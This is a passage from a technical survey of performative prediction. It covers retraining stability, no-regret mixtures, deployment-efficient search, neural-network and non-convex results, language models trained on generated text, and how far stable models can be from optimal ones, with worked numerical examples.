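| Convex | One gradient step per example | 3GB/(2√T) |
| γ-strongly convex | One gradient step per example, or refitting to all past examples | G²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
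| Squared or logistic loss, no penalty | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | Proportional to d log T/T |

In the threshold example, G = 2, B = 1 and γ = 2. The bound for convex losses guarantees δ = 0.01 after 90,000 rounds, and the bound for strongly convex losses guarantees it after about 770. These bounds hold on average over the random examples. A version that holds with high probability has an extra term of order 1/√T, and Farina and Perdomo leave open whether that term is necessary.

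Follow-the-leader, a method from online learning, refits to all past examples, while plain retraining uses only the latest data. Starting at ½ in the threshold example, follow-the-leader gives 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429 and so on, with every second value rising toward ½. An even mix of its models misses stability by 0.12 after 10 rounds, 0.018 after 100 and 0.0024 after 1,000. Plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong by 1 every time. An even mix of those two models misses stability by 0.75, no matter how long the learner continues.

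The same proof works when several companies deploy models that affect each other's data, such as competing navigation apps. Adhyyan Narang and colleagues had earlier proved that retraining converges in this setting if the squares of the companies' ρ values add up to less than 1. If each company's ρ is 0.4, this condition holds for at most six companies. Farina and Perdomo don't need this condition. If every company uses a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of their joint choices is stable for each of them.

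They also extend the result to data that depend on every model the learner has deployed. This guarantee is weaker because it covers only the rounds that have taken place. No fixed model would have had a much lower loss on those data, but drawing again from the same models later may produce different data.

### What a stable mixture guarantees

A stable mixture only has to do as well as any single model, and a single model makes the same prediction whichever model the learner drew. In the even mix of 0.49 and 0.5, the outcome is always 1 after a prediction of 0.49 and always 0 after a prediction of 0.5. An analyst who sorted the records by the model in use could predict every outcome, while the mixture's own predictions are wrong by about a half each time. If these were epidemic forecasts like those of Boeken and colleagues, the learner's random draw would decide whether the epidemic happened,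 and people could not learn from either forecast what was coming.

Under follow-the-leader, the predictions approach ½, but the outcome switches between 0 and 1 in every round. Farina and Perdomo argue that their theorem helps explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. In this example, their claim holds for the learner's parameters but not for the people the model affects.

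A stable mixture removes the usual reason for replacing a model, because if an institution fits a new model to its pooled records, the new model will not do noticeably better. This holds even for strong and abrupt effects that no earlier guarantee covered. Stability is most useful to an institution that would otherwise keep retraining, and much less useful to someone who needs to act on an individual prediction.

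### How few deployments are enough

A no-regret algorithm deploys a new model in every round, and releasing a model often takes far more resources than collecting data. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (September 2026), Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release only a few dozen models a year. They reduce the number of deployments from a polynomial in 1/δ to about d log(1/δ).

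The first step is a direct proof that stable mixtures exist. The proof uses a game in which the learner picks a mixture and a critic picks a single model φ. The critic's score is how much lower φ's loss is than the mixture's on the data that results from deploying the mixture. If the critic chooses first, the learner can deploy φ itself, and the score is zero. When the loss is convex, the minimax theorem implies that the order of play does not matter. So when the learner chooses first, it can still keep the critic's score as close to zero as it likes.

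Randomizing cannot guarantee stability for every non-convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give a counterexample with the loss 1 − (φ − z)², for predictions φ between 0 and 1, where the outcome z equals the prediction θ that the learner deploys. Nobody would use this loss to measure accuracy, since it is highest when the prediction is right. Every deployed prediction is right, so the learner always has the maximum loss of 1. For the same outcome, predicting φ = 0 would lower the loss by θ², and predicting φ = 1 would lower it by (1 − θ)². These two reductions average at least ¼ for every θ, so for any mixture of deployed predictions, at least one of the two fixed predictions lowers the expected loss by ¼ or more.

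With a convex loss, the algorithm turns the existence proof into a search.

1. The learner deploys a model from the middle of the region still under consideration and collects a batch of data.
2. It computes the average gradient of the loss on those data and discards the part of the region where the slope points uphill.
3. After about d log(1/δ) deployments, the region is so small that every alternative φ fails to beat at least one of the deployed models by more than about δ on that model's own data.
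4. The learner computes weights for the deployed models so that no φ beats their weighted mixture by more than about δ. This step needs no new deployments.

In the threshold example, the search deploys 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375, 0.469, 0.484 and 0.492. After these seven deployments, a nearly even mix of 0.5 and 0.492 misses stability by about 0.004. Follow-the-leader needs more than 500 rounds to get that close.

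For ten parameters and δ = 0.001, the new algorithm needs d log(1/δ), or about 70, deployments, while a gradient method on a convex loss needs 1/δ² = 1,000,000, again leaving out constants. The new algorithm doesn't reduce the amount of data, because each deployment needs a batch of about 1/δ² examples, or 1/δ if the loss is strongly convex. Its number of deployments also grows with d, so for a model with a million parameters and δ = 0.01, it needs 4.6 million deployments, compared with 10,000 for the gradient method.

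Farina and Perdomo also prove that no algorithm can do much better when δ is at most about 1/d. They design a population whose response to a deployed model θ reveals only the value and slope of a convex function f at θ. Averaging the models in any stable mixture for this population gives a point that nearly minimizes f. An algorithm that found stable mixtures in far fewer deployments could therefore minimize convex functions with fewer measurements than earlier work has proved necessary.

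### Averaging a mixture into one model

An institution may prefer not to randomize, if only because two identical applicants could then get different predictions. It could instead deploy the average of the models in the mixture, but the average isn't always stable. Averaging 0.49 and 0.5 gives 0.495, and deploying 0.495 makes the outcome 1, so it is far from stable.

The September paper shows that averaging works when ρ is at most 1, provided that the mixture is stable in a slightly stronger sense, which the paper calls EVI-stability. It measures each deployed model's possible improvement by the slope of the loss at that model instead of by the actual difference in loss. With a convex loss, the slope never understates the improvement, so a mixture that passes the stricter test also passes the ordinary one. If a mixture is EVI-stable within δ, its average model misses stability by at most

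δ + ½(εβ − γ) × S,

where S is a number, never negative, that grows with the spread of the models in the mixture. The term with εβ is there because the average model brings about different data from the models it replaces. The term with γ is there because, on any fixed data set, a strongly convex loss favours the average over the spread-out models. When ρ ≤ 1, εβ is no larger than γ, and the average is stable within δ.

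Ordinary stability of the mixture is not enough, because a mixture can be stable and still be far from the unique stable model that retraining would find. Suppose the outcome is two thirds of the prediction, so that ρ = ⅔ under squared error and the only stable model is 0. Farina and Perdomo consider a mixture that predicts 0 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time. Its average loss is 0.083. The best single prediction on the pooled data, 0.5, has the same loss, so the mixture is exactly stable. Its average prediction, 0.75, is not stable, because it brings about an outcome of 0.5. Always predicting 0 would give no loss. The search algorithm avoids such mixtures if its batches are large enough, because the mixtures it finds are then EVI-stable.

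Searching for a mixture and then averaging it is therefore a new way to find a single stable model. Its bound on the number of deployments does not grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas retraining at ρ = 0.99 may need about 460 rounds to cut the distance to the stable model a hundredfold. Farina and Perdomo describe their method as the first with a guarantee at ρ = 1 for a learner who has only samples, since the ellipsoid result of Anagnostides and colleagues assumes exact retraining.

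Being stable within δ is not the same as being close to the stable model, however. The squared distance between them is at most

2δ/((γ − εβ)(1 − ρ)²),

which with γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9 equals 2,000δ. To guarantee a distance of 0.1, δ has to be 0.000005. The logarithm keeps the number of deployments modest, but the guarantee then asks for a batch of about 40 billion examples at each one, before constants.

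## Stability for neural networks and other non-convex models

The guarantees so far need a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, and plain retraining needs it to be strongly convex. Neural networks don't have such a loss. For example, a small network that predicts a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, gives the same predictions with parameters (a, b) = (2, 1) and (−2, −1) because the minus signs cancel. The midpoint of these two settings is (0, 0), which predicts 0 for every x, so it fits the data badly if the other two fit well. A convex loss is never higher at the midpoint than the average of its values at the ends. Larger networks have far more of these duplicate settings, since swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the predictions unchanged.

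The basic convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply. More than one parameter setting can be optimal for the same data, so the retraining rule G(θ) is not well defined. Retraining on nearly identical data could also return (2, 1) in one round and (−2, −1) in the next, a large change in the parameters that makes no difference to the people the model affects.

### Measuring change in the predictions

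Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, work with a model's predictions instead of its parameters. They assume the data depend on the prediction function f, so two parameter settings that give the same predictions lead to the same data. The distance ‖f − g‖ between two models is the root mean square difference between their predictions over the population before any deployment. The loss has to be strongly convex only in the prediction, which is true of squared error for any network.

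They also measure the shift in the data differently, using the χ² divergence. This is the squared change in each possible example's probability, divided by its old probability and summed over all examples. If a coin's probability of heads goes from 50% to 60%, the divergence is 0.01/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.04. Their theorem has three conditions.

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction, and its slope in the prediction is never larger than M.
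- The χ² divergence between the data of two models f and g is at most s‖f − g‖². The number s takes the place of the sensitivity ε.
- The mean squared difference between two models' predictions on the original population is at most C times what it is on any deployed model's data. This holds with C = 2 if no deployment makes any kind of person less than half as common as before.

If the set of available models is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two models' predictions is also an available model, one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

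√(Cs) × M/γ.

When this is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable set of predictions, whichever parameters produce them.

The proof follows the outline of the basic one but bounds the effect of a shift in the data differently. The basic proof relies on the gradient of the loss changing only a little when the data move a short distance. This proof allows the gradient to be as large as M anywhere and bounds the effect by how much more or less common each example becomes, as measured by the χ² divergence.

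Mofakhami and colleagues show that the earth mover's distance would not work in its place. In their counterexample, a model predicts (w/ε)x, where w is between 1 and 3, and deploying it moves everyone's feature x to εw. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75. With ε = 0.01, deploying w = 1.5 moves the feature to 0.015, where the best fit is w = 2.5. Deploying w = 2.5 moves the feature to 0.025, where the best fit is w = 1.5 again. The feature moves by only 0.01, but the models are so steep that retraining alternates between these two values of w forever. The same happens for any smaller ε.

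The χ² divergence rules this case out because it is infinite whenever a new model leads to examples that were impossible before. It also rules out some ordinary cases. If every borrower in a finite set of records lowers a feature slightly, nearly all the new values are absent from the original records, so the theorem doesn't cover the credit simulator of Perdomo and colleagues.

The theorem also doesn't quite cover a network of fixed size, because the set of available models isn't convex. For example, averaging the predictions of two networks with six hidden units each can require a network with twelve. For this case, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error. If the network can always come within κ of the best possible predictions and √(Cs) × M/γ is below ½, retraining approaches the stable predictions until it is within some multiple of κ, and may then keep moving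 within that distance.

### A network that scores loans

Their experiment uses public credit records with 11 features and a network with one hidden layer of six units. The bank rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + r, where f(x) is the predicted risk, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 − r, and r is a fixed minimum. Applicants react much as in the later simulation by Khorsandi and colleagues, with rejected ones redrawing their changeable features, here from another applicant's record. Under this rule s = C = 1/r, M = 1 − r and γ = 1, so

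√(Cs) × M/γ = (1 − r)/r.

The result for convex sets of models requires r above ½, and the one for networks requires r above ⅔. Mofakhami and colleagues tried r = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. They report that, as the theory predicts, retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9. At those values it also converged with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. The theory does not cover 0.1 or 0.4.

The feedback in the two guaranteed cases is weak. When r = 0.9, the bank rejects at least 90% of applicants whatever the model predicts, and no kind of applicant becomes more than 10% rarer or more common. The theorem's constants give a neighbourhood of about 5κ for r = 0.9 but about 45κ for r = 0.7. Because all predictions lie between 0 and 0.3 when r = 0.7, the second guarantee is empty unless the network can fit to within less than 0.007. The plots track loss and accuracy, and a steady loss is weaker evidence of stability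 than steady predictions would be.

Mofakhami and colleagues point out that people often react to decisions rather than predictions, and leave that case open. This gap is serious because their conditions fail when a bank rejects everyone whose prediction is above a cutoff. If all predictions rise by 0.01, perhaps 1% of applicants cross the cutoff and change their behaviour. The divergence is then roughly proportional to 0.01, but the theorem requires it to be at most s × 0.0001. For a rise of 0.001, the ratio of the divergence to the squared change is ten times larger, and it keeps growing as the rise shrinks, so no finite s is large enough.

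### Settling for a zero gradient

Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, object that this approach still requires the learner to find the exact best fit in every round, which for a network is itself a non-convex problem. Under their weaker condition, a model is stationary performatively stable if the average gradient of the loss is zero on the data the model induces. This gradient includes only the learning part and omits the steering part. If the loss is strongly convex, such a model is also performatively stable. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides and colleagues call essentially the same condition the natural local relaxation of stability.

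Li and Wai analyse greedy deployment, which releases the model after every gradient step. They assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate as the parameters change, that the map has sensitivity ε, and that the loss changes by at most L₀ per unit of change in the data. A bounded loss can replace the last assumption if the shift is measured differently. They need no upper limit on ε, but the guarantee gets weaker as ε grows because the gradient may never reach zero.

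A gradient step lowers the loss on the current data by roughly half the step size times the squared gradient. Releasing the updated model then shifts the data by at most ε times the length of the step, which can raise the loss by up to L₀ε times that length. The decrease scales with the square of the gradient, while the possible increase scales only with the gradient itself. Close to a stationary point, where the gradient is small, the increase can therefore exceed the decrease, and the proof can no longer guarantee progress. Noise makes this worse because a step based on a single example has some length even when the average gradient is zero, so it shifts the data without lowering the loss on average.

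In the long run, the average squared gradient is at most

4L₀ε(σ + L₀ε),

where σ is the noise in the gradient (in the simplest case, where it doesn't grow with the gradient itself). With L₀ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.04, a gradient of length 0.2. Without noise it is 0.0004, a gradient of length 0.02. Averaging over more examples per step reduces the noise. Lazy deployment helps as well. With 10,000 steps between releases, the bound is about 0.0027.

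Li and Wai tested this on two simulated populations. In the first, people shifted their features against the weights of a linear classifier with a non-convex loss. After a million steps of greedy deployment, the squared gradient had levelled off at a value that was higher when people reacted more strongly. Lazy deployment lowered this value. In the second, a network with 3,421 parameters filtered 4,601 real emails while simulated spammers adjusted their messages to lower the score it gave them. The squared gradient became small, but it changed little when the spammers reacted much more strongly. Li and Wai suspect that their model of the reaction is the reason, but leave the question open. Lazy deployment improved relative to greedy deployment as the reaction grew stronger, as the theory predicts, but the network experiment provides no clear evidence for the predicted bias.

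### What the two notions guarantee

If predictions are stable in the sense of Mofakhami and colleagues, a learner who retrains from scratch on the data the model induces and finds the best fit will get the same predictions, possibly from different parameters. Stationarity only means that small adjustments to the model bring no first-order improvement on that data. A company that keeps training a stationary model would have little reason to change it, but training a new one from scratch might produce a very different model.

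Stationary models can also be very bad. The tiny network with a = b = 0 predicts 0 for everyone, but it is stationary because its gradient is zero on every data set. In the non-convex counterexample of Farina and Perdomo, every deployed prediction is at a maximum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so every model is stationary.

Large models fit neither set of assumptions well. Training stops long before an exact best fit, and a new version often has a different size or design, so successive models don't come from one fixed set. The guarantee for greedy deployment also requires far more releases than any company makes. Its bound contains a second term that shrinks with the number of releases T. If the starting loss is 1 above its minimum and the other constants are 1, this term is 6/√T, which falls to 0.04 after 22,500 releases, or 625 years for a platform that releases 36 models a year.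 The bound is a worst case and real training may settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Retraining when part of the outcome is fixed

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) also works with predictions, but assumes a particular reaction so that it can allow very strong effects. The average outcome after deploying a model h is αf* + βh, where f* is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, α is its strength, and β is the strength of the feedback. In the paper's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. Quality is the stable signal, and the feedback arises because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently. The model may change which videos people see in any way, as long as none disappears entirely. The paper also assumes that the learner can fit any function.

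Under squared error with a penalty of τ times the squared prediction, retraining gives

next model = (αf* + β × current model)/(1 + τ).

Without a penalty, retraining converges only if β is between −1 and 1. A large enough penalty makes it converge for any β, to the model αf*/(1 + τ − β). With α = 0.1, β = 3 and τ = 6, the limit is 0.025f*. These predictions are tiny, but they still rank the videos by quality, even though the platform's own influence is thirty times as strong as the signal.

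This limit is stable only for the penalized loss. The stable model for the original loss is αf*/(1 − β), which here is −0.05f*. It satisfies the definition, since 0.1f* + 3 × (−0.05f*) = −0.05f*, but it ranks the worst videos first. Hardt presents his result as a reason why retraining finds something real in the data, but when β is above 1, retraining does so only because it doesn't converge to the performatively stable model.

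If only the ranking matters, the learner can instead rescale each model to a fixed size before releasing it. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches that of f* for any positive β, though slowly when the feedback is strong. With α = 0.1 and β = 3, the angle between the model and the signal takes up to 75 rounds to fall from 90° to 10°.

These results depend on the feedback being equally strong for all videos. Hardt also treats the case where its strength varies. Retraining still converges under a large enough penalty, but the ranking can change. With a penalty of 1, two videos with the same signal of 0.1 and feedback strengths of 0.5 and 0.9 get predictions of 0.067 and 0.091. The second ranks higher only because its audience responds more to promotion.

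### Language models trained on generated text

Hardt applies the same idea to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Suppose each round's training text is a mix. A share λ comes from the current model P, and the rest is fresh text with the fixed distribution P*. Under the usual loss, the best fit has the same next-token frequencies as its training text, so the next model is

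(1 − λ)P* + λP.

Each round therefore multiplies the model's difference from P* by λ. If 90% of the text is generated, 35% of the difference is left after 10 rounds and 0.003% after 100. The difference still goes to zero if the fresh share shrinks over time, provided that the shares add up to infinity. If the fresh share starts at a half and halves every round, the shares add up to only 1, and about 29% of the original difference remains forever.

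Developers often keep old data, which greatly slows convergence. If every round adds the same amount of text to a growing pool, and 10% of the added text is fresh, the difference shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1) after t rounds, so each halving takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. If the original pool is as large as one round's additions, about 66% of the difference remains after 100 rounds.

In this theory, a model trained only on its own text (λ = 1) is exactly stable, however poor it is, because it already fits that text perfectly. Real models learn from finite samples, and Hardt cites work by Shumailov and colleagues and by Alemohammad and colleagues on how repeated training on generated text can make models lose part of the distribution or degenerate. His equations don't capture this because they assume unlimited text and an exact fit in every context. He also cites findings by Gerstgrasser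 and colleagues, among others, that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize the process, which agrees with his result. His paper contains proofs but no experiments.

The work on generated text is relevant to stability because it examines whether successive models converge. But it doesn't cover how a language model changes what people write. Hardt treats P*, the distribution of fresh text, as fixed, although people who read a model's output may pick up its phrasing. If half of the supposedly fresh text followed the current model's distribution, the 90% share of generated text would in effect be 95%, and convergence would take about twice as long. Developers could test stability more directly by retraining a released model on text that people wrote after its release and comparing the old and new models on that text.

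## How far a stable model can be from an optimal one

Retraining until the model stops changing produces a stable model at best, and its performative risk may be higher than the lowest possible. In the coin example the difference was only 0.0042. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that stable and optimal models are close under certain conditions, and Kehrenberg and colleagues still say a stable model approximates an optimal one well when such conditions hold. But Miller and colleagues showed in 2021 that a stable model can be the worst model available, even in a problem that meets every condition for retraining to converge.

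### The 2020 bound

Let L be the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

The theorem doesn't require a smooth loss or a ρ below 1, so it also covers stable models that retraining would fail to find.

The proof follows the optimal model's loss from the stable model's data to its own. Let d be the distance between the two models.

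1. The stable model is the best fit to its own data. By strong convexity, the optimal model's loss on those data is higher than the stable model's by at least (γ/2)d².
2. If the learner deploys the optimal model instead, the data move by at most εd, so the optimal model's loss changes by at most Lεd.
3. After this change, the optimal model's loss is its performative risk, which can't exceed the stable model's. The loss must therefore have fallen by at least (γ/2)d².

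So (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, and dividing by (γ/2)d gives the bound d ≤ 2Lε/γ. For the biased coin with μ = ε = 0.2 and θ between 0 and 1, L = γ = 2, so the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is 0.083. Under squared error, L is finite only if the outcomes are bounded, because the loss changes faster as the error grows.

### What a small distance means for the loss

An institution cares about the loss rather than the parameters. Let L_θ be the most the loss can change per unit of change in the parameters. Switching from the stable to the optimal model changes the loss by at most L_θd through the model and by at most Lεd through the data. Perdomo and colleagues combine this with the bound on d to get

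PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ 2Lε(L_θ + Lε)/γ.

In the coin example, L_θ = 3 and the limit is 1.36. This limit is too loose to be useful, because a model that gives every coin even odds has a loss of only 0.25.

The steps of the proof give a tighter limit, which Perdomo and colleagues don't state. Switching to the optimal model first raises the loss by at least (γ/2)d² and then lowers it by at most Lεd. The net fall can't exceed Lεd − (γ/2)d², which is largest at d = Lε/γ, so

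PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ L²ε²/(2γ).

This limit is 0.04 for the coin, still about ten times the actual difference. It is proportional to the square of the sensitivity ε, so halving ε cuts it to a quarter.

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, γ is zero and neither limit applies. Perdomo and colleagues add a penalty on the distance from a starting model to handle this case. A larger penalty brings the stable and optimal models for the penalized loss closer together but makes that loss a worse approximation of the original. They balance the two effects with a penalty proportional to √ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1 and the allowed models are at most 1 apart, retraining converges to a model whose performative risk under the original loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times √ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.1 times the constant.

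Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, derive similar bounds for a learner who has few samples and fits each model to the worst data distribution near the observed one. They bound both the distance between the stable and optimal models in this setting and the difference in their risk. More retraining doesn't reduce these gaps, because they are between two exact solutions.

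### A stable model that is the worst of all

In Miller and colleagues' example, the outcome z always equals εθ when the learner deploys θ, and the loss of a model φ is −βφz + (γ/2)φ². If β = γ = 1, ε = 0.6 and parameters lie between −1 and 1, then ρ = 0.6 and the convergence theorem applies.

The best fit to an outcome z is φ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, and the learner settles at 0. The performative risk is

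PR(θ) = −0.6θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.1θ²,

which is highest at 0 and lowest at 1 and −1. The table follows a learner who starts at θ = 1, one of the two optimal models.

| Round | New model | Loss of the old model | Loss of the new model on the same data | Loss after the data react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.100 | −0.180 | −0.036 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.036 | −0.065 | −0.013 |
| 3 | 0.216 | −0.013 | −0.023 | −0.005 |

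In every round, the new model has lower loss on the current data, but deploying it raises the loss above its level before the round. The final gap in loss between the stable model and the optimal one is 0.1. If the parameters ranged from −R to R, the gap would be 0.1R², which grows without bound as R increases.

The 2020 bound holds here but doesn't rule out any allowed model. The loss changes with z at a rate of |φ|, which is at most 1, so L = 1 and the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.6/1 = 1.2, but every allowed model is already within 1 of 0. Widening the range to R doesn't help, because L grows to R and the bound to 1.2R. The tighter limit on the loss doesn't rule out any allowed model either, because it allows a gap of 0.18 and the performative risk varies by only 0.1 over the whole range.

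### The same problem under squared error

A reasonable objection is that this loss doesn't measure prediction error. It equals half the squared error, (φ − z)²/2, minus z²/2. The z²/2 term doesn't depend on φ, so both losses have the same best fit on any fixed data, and retraining takes the same path under either. But under half the squared error, the performative risk is (0.6θ − θ)²/2 = 0.08θ², which is lowest at 0, so the stable model is optimal and its forecast is exactly right. It is the worst model under the original loss only because the −z²/2 term rewards large outcomes.

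The following illustration, made up for this point and not taken from the literature, uses plain squared error. A forecaster announces a number θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is then either 2(1 − |θ|) or −2(1 − |θ|), with equal chance. Forecasts far from 0 in either direction make the outcome less variable, as might happen if a regulator restrained trading whenever someone forecast a large price change. The average outcome is 0 whatever the forecast, so 0 is always the best fit and the only stable forecast. The performative risk is

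PR(θ) = 4(1 − |θ|)² + θ².

| Forecast | Possible outcomes | Forecast minus average outcome | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stable) | 2 or −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.8 (optimal) | 0.4 or −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The stable forecast, 0, is the true mean, and it has the highest risk of any forecast. The optimal forecasts, 0.8 and −0.8, are wrong about the mean and never match the outcome, but their risk is a fifth as high, entirely because they make the outcome less variable. So the objection fails as a general defence of stable models, although the forecast of 0 is still better for a reader who wants to know what will happen.

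The reaction in this illustration is strong, with ρ = 2. Replacing the 2 in the outcome with 0.6 gives a weaker reaction, with ρ = 0.6. If only forecasts between −0.5 and 0.5 are allowed, the stable forecast is again 0 and again the worst, with a risk of 0.36 against 0.265 for the optimal forecasts of about ±0.26. Without that limit it would not be the worst, because a forecast of 1 would have a risk of 1. Whether a stable model is the worst therefore depends partly on which other models the learner could choose.

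In one of Miller and colleagues' squared-error examples, the outcome has a fixed mean μ and a standard deviation of ε times the forecast. The stable forecast is μ, and the optimal one is μ/(1 + ε²). With μ = 10 and ε = 0.5, the stable forecast is 10, with an average loss (half the squared error) of 12.5, and the optimal forecast is 8, with an average loss of 10. The gap in average loss grows with μ², so they call the stable forecast arbitrarily suboptimal. The relative gap is milder, since the stable forecast's average loss is always 1 + ε² times the optimal one's, here 25% higher.

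In another of their examples, the average outcome equals the forecast θ, and the spread of outcomes is proportional to θ. Every model is therefore stable, so stability can't help a learner choose between them. The performative risk, however, is proportional to θ². Forecasts of 1 and 10 are both correct on average, but the expected squared error is 100 times as high for the forecast of 10.

### Two thresholds

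Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when ε is below γ/β, that is, when ρ is below 1. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β), that is, when ρ is at most ½. Their theorem also requires the map to satisfy mixture dominance, which roughly means that DPR(θ, φ) is convex in the deployed model θ.

The factor of 2 is easiest to see with one parameter, where the curvature of the performative risk is a sum:

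curvature of PR = (curvature of DPR in φ) + 2 × (mixed term) + (curvature of DPR in θ).

The mixed term is the rate at which the slope in φ changes as the deployed model θ changes. Sensitivity and smoothness keep it between −εβ and εβ. The curvature in φ is at least γ, and under mixture dominance the curvature in θ is nonnegative, so the total curvature is at least γ − 2εβ. The mixed term counts twice in this total because θ both makes the predictions and shifts the data. It counts only once in retraining, where it determines how far the best fit moves when the deployed model changes.

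In the example where the stable model is the worst, the sum is 1 − 2 × 0.6 + 0 = −0.2, so the risk curves downwards. Perdomo and colleagues had already found that the biased coin's performative risk can be concave when ε is between ½ and 1, a range in which retraining still converges.

| Strength of effects | Retraining | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| ρ at most ½ | Converges | Convex under mixture dominance |
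| ρ between ½ and 1 | Converges | Can be concave, with the stable model the worst |
| ρ of 1 or more | Can fail to converge | Can be convex or concave |

The middle range is the most awkward because an institution may see its loss rise after each deployment and retrain in response, which in the example raises the loss further.

Neither threshold is necessary. With half the squared error and an outcome of 0.6θ, the outcome's dependence on θ contributes 0.36 to the curvature of the performative risk. The total is 1 − 1.2 + 0.36 = 0.16, so the risk is convex. Mixture dominance can't be dropped, though. The made-up illustration violates it, and its risk has a peak at a forecast of 0 however weak the reaction is. Convexity also doesn't make the stable model optimal. In the example with forecasts of 10 and 8, the two models differ even though the performative risk is convex for every ε.

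### The gap in simulations

Miller and colleagues simulated a linear regression in which deploying a model shifts every outcome by the same amount, which depends on the model's weights. With ε = 0.01, greedy and lazy deployment came close to the lowest performative risk. With ε = 100, neither made progress, and methods designed to find the optimum did far better.

Part of this gap comes from the model class. The features average to zero and the model has no constant term, so its best fit ignores a shift that is the same for everyone, and the whole shift ends up in the error. If the model had a constant term and the outcomes reacted only to the other weights, a stable model would match the shift exactly. Its error would then contain only noise, so it would also be optimal.

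Miller and colleagues also ran the credit-scoring simulator with ε = 0.0001, which is below γ/(2β). The methods that aim at the optimum reached significantly higher accuracy than greedy and lazy deployment. They take this as further evidence that stable models have significantly worse performative risk than optimal ones, even when performative effects are this weak.

The bounds make that reading doubtful. Suppose the penalty is the same as in the 2020 simulator, so that γ is about 0.054. A model with all weights at zero has a loss of 0.69, so the optimal model's loss is at most 0.69. Since the penalty is part of the loss, the optimal model's weight vector has a length of at most about 5. That length limits how fast its loss can change with the features, so L is at most about 5 in the proof. The stable and optimal models then lie within 0.02 of each other, and their risks differ by less than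 0.00001. A visible difference in accuracy more likely comes from how far each method had converged with the samples it had.

### How retraining can pass the optimum

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues trace the paths of several algorithms over the decoupled risk. In one of their examples, repeated gradient descent approaches the optimal model, then passes it and stops at the stable one, where the risk is higher.

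A pricing problem in the same paper, by Zachary Izzo and colleagues, shows why this happens. A company sets a price θ, average demand is μ₀ − εθ, and the loss is minus the revenue. The experiments use ε = 1.5 and a μ₀ of around 6 for each product. In data from one deployment, demand looks fixed, so a higher price looks better whenever demand is positive. With μ₀ = 6, the only stable price is 4, where demand and revenue are both zero. The optimal price is 2, which gives a revenue of 6. The loss has no curvature in the price when demand is held fixed, so the 2020 bound doesn't apply.

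With the paper's step size of 0.1 and a starting price of 0, the price after four gradient steps is 1.91 and revenue is 5.99. After ten steps the price is 3.21 and revenue has dropped to 3.79. After twenty steps revenue is 0.89, and it keeps falling towards zero.

The two slopes of the decoupled risk at a stable model can be used to limit the gap between its performative risk and the optimum. The slope along the training axis is zero there, so the slope of the performative risk equals s, the slope along the deployment axis. If the performative risk has a curvature of at least λ everywhere, a standard inequality for convex functions shows that the gap is at most s²/(2λ). In both the pricing and coin examples, this limit equals the actual gap. At the stable price, s = 6 and λ = 3, which gives the lost revenue of 6. For the coin, s = −0.1 and λ = 1.2, which gives 0.0042. Sanguino Bautiste and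 colleagues tracked both slopes while training on 100 products and found that under repeated gradient descent only the slope along the training axis went to zero. A company that only retrains can't use this limit, because it doesn't know the slope along the deployment axis.

They also compared the two aims on public credit records, using a neural network with 100 hidden units and borrowers who could change every feature. They set ε to 10 because the performative effect disappears when ε is small. A method that follows the full gradient of the performative risk reached higher accuracy and a lower loss than repeated gradient descent. However, the researchers gave the first method the rule by which borrowers react, which no real bank would know. The network's performative risk also isn't convex, so the difference between the two methods only roughly measures the distance between a stable and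 an optimal model.

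## How to search for an optimal model

Retraining needs only the data that the current model produces. Searching for the optimal model requires comparing models on the data each would produce, and the learner has no such data for models it has not deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that finding the optimum requires exploring the entire distribution map, even when the map is very smooth.

Another obstacle is that the performative risk can have several local minima even if the loss is convex. In the made-up example of a forecaster whose large forecasts calm a market, the risk had a peak at 0 and equally low minima at 0.8 and −0.8. If the market reacted less to negative forecasts, the minimum on that side would be higher, but a learner who started at −0.1 and only moved downhill would still end up there.

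### When the performative risk is convex

If the risk is convex, moving downhill from any starting point leads to the optimum. The convexity theorem of Miller and colleagues requires mixture dominance as well as weak performative effects (ρ of at most ½). Mixture dominance compares two ways of combining models θ and θ′. The learner can deploy their weighted average, αθ + (1 − α)θ′, or deploy them separately and pool the data, taking a share α from D(θ) and the rest from D(θ′). The condition holds if no fixed model φ does worse on the average model's data than on the pooled data:

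DPR(αθ + (1 − α)θ′, φ) ≤ α DPR(θ, φ) + (1 − α) DPR(θ′, φ).

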